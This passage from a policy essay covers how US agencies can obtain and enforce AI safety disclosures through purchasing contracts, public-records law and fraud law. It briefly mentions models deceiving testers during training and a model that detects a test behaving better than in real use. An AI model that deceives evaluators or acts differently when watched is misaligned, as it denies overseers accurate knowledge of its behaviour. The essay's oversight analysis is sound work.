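Purchasing conditions bind only companies that sell to the government. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Until then, agencies have nothing to buy from it, however capable its internal models become. Developers that already sell to agencies can also leave when their contracts end, and those with the worst test results have the most reason to leave.

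Free software and gifts can bypass purchasing rules. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes a city that didn't handle philanthropic gifts like ordinary purchases. Key officials and council members didn't know about the city's AI partnership. An agency can close this gap by applying its disclosure terms to anything its staff use for work, whatever the price.

Open-weight models remain a problem because when an agency downloads one under a free license, the White House memorandum M-26-04 doesn't apply and there may be no seller to sign disclosure terms. The agency can run its own tests, but they may not reveal whether the developer saw the model deceive its testers during training, or which dangerous data the developer left out. If disclosure terms made closed models slower to buy, some agencies might switch to open ones and learn less about their developers.

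### Who gets to read the reports

The public will probably not see the reports that developers hand over. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but the agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally required an agency that withheld a company's information to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm.

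The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Court ruled 6–3 that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some genuine harm.

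An unpublished biology test easily fits the Court's description if the contract promises confidentiality. An agency that wants to be able to release a result later should therefore leave that promise out, or limit it to specific details such as the steps of a weapons protocol. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the exemption didn't cover federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their employees, because those figures weren't commercial information. A developer could much more easily show that test results for its product are commercial.

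An official who releases a company's secrets without legal authority can also face criminal charges. The Supreme Court considered what counts as authority in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing its affirmative action reports. According to the lead opinion in *Georgia*, the Court found that Congress, in statutes including the procurement act, was "not concerned with public disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information". An agency rule declaring vendors' reports public is therefore a weak legal basis for releasing them. The developer's written consent to publication is a much better basis, though it can't waive the rights of a supplier whose secrets appear in the same document.

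Confidentiality can also keep reports from officials who could use them. A contracting officer has little use for a 200-page account of a model's behavior in hacking tests, while the government's AI testing center and the national laboratories have people who could read it critically. The contract should name these institutions as permitted readers so that nobody has to argue about their access after a test produces a worrying result.

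### Punishing false statements

Under the False Claims Act, a company that lies to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. Private citizens can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. This matters for AI because an employee who saw a manager delete a bad test result could reveal what a contracting officer could not learn from the system card. Most courts have allowed these private suits, but a federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that they are unconstitutional.

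The false statement must also be material, meaning important to the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic where many of the staff were unlicensed or unsupervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid for their work using codes that implied they were qualified. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a service but leaves out a violation that makes the description misleading. It also called the materiality standard "demanding". The government can't make a term material just by calling it material, and if officials pay in full while knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

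Many AI contracts will contain the "material" label because M-26-04 calls for it. Arnold & Porter notes that contractors have good arguments that a similar statement in the 2026 contractor order on diversity programs isn't decisive. Officials' later conduct matters more. Suppose an agency requires red-teaming reports from ten vendors, receives four and pays all ten. If one of the four reports turns out to be false, the vendor that submitted it will argue that the reports never mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

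Low prices also weaken the threat of triple damages, since three times the price of a $1 subscription is only $3. The fixed penalties would still apply, and the agency could ban the company from future contracts, but a developer with billions in revenue would worry less about either than about triple damages on a large contract.

Fraud law also works much better for factual claims than for judgments. A developer makes a false statement if it reports that its model failed 70% of hacking tasks when the model failed 30%, but probably not if it writes "we consider the remaining risk acceptable", unless it privately believed otherwise. The disclosures that are safest under the First Amendment are mostly the ones the government can enforce.

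### Checking what a developer reports

A report can be accurate and still mislead the agency. Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each hacking task and reports a success rate of 10%. With better tools and twenty attempts, the same model might have solved half of them. No one has lied, and nobody has committed fraud. To catch this, an agency needs a good deal more than the score:

- the exact version that the developer tested, so that the agency can compare it with the one it received
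- the tasks, tools, time limits and number of attempts
- complete logs for at least a sample of the tests, including ones the developer stopped early or left out of its summary
- access to a version with fewer safeguards, if the agency is worried about what a thief could do
- people who can rerun some of the tests and recognize a strange result

The first three can go in almost any contract. The fourth is harder to get from a commercial seller, so the testing center's voluntary agreements with developers are useful. The last is a staffing problem, which a contract can't fix. Rerunning tests also has limits, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. The agency can find some of that worse behavior by reading logs from ordinary use, if the contract lets it keep them.

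### Purchasing offices as regulators

Researchers disagree about whether purchasing offices should be responsible for obtaining safety information from AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement "a core governance tool" because it determines how technology enters government, often years before a regulator examines it. According to Tech Policy Press, purchasing is one of the few ways governments can influence AI vendors while there are no federal rules for them. Its researchers interviewed nineteen employees of seven US cities and found that purchasing practices varied widely.

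*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". In *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, Sanchez-Graells also argues against leaving AI regulation to contracts. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains part of the reason in a review of his work. A purchasing office normally works for the department that wants the product. Asking it to police both that department and the vendor reverses its role, which is least realistic when the office is part of the department that will use the AI.

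The critics are right about regulation in general, and their argument applies to disclosure in one important respect. A purchasing officer whose colleagues want a chatbot quickly has little reason to delay the purchase because a biology score is missing. Under *Escobar*, every exception the officer grants is also evidence that the requirement was never material, which makes the problem more serious.

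Collecting a document is a much smaller task than regulating an industry, and purchasing offices do it every day. If the testing center set the list of required tests and interpreted the answers, a contracting officer would only need to check whether the file was complete. Someone outside the buying department would also have to approve any waiver, and agencies would have to be willing to withhold payment for an incomplete file.
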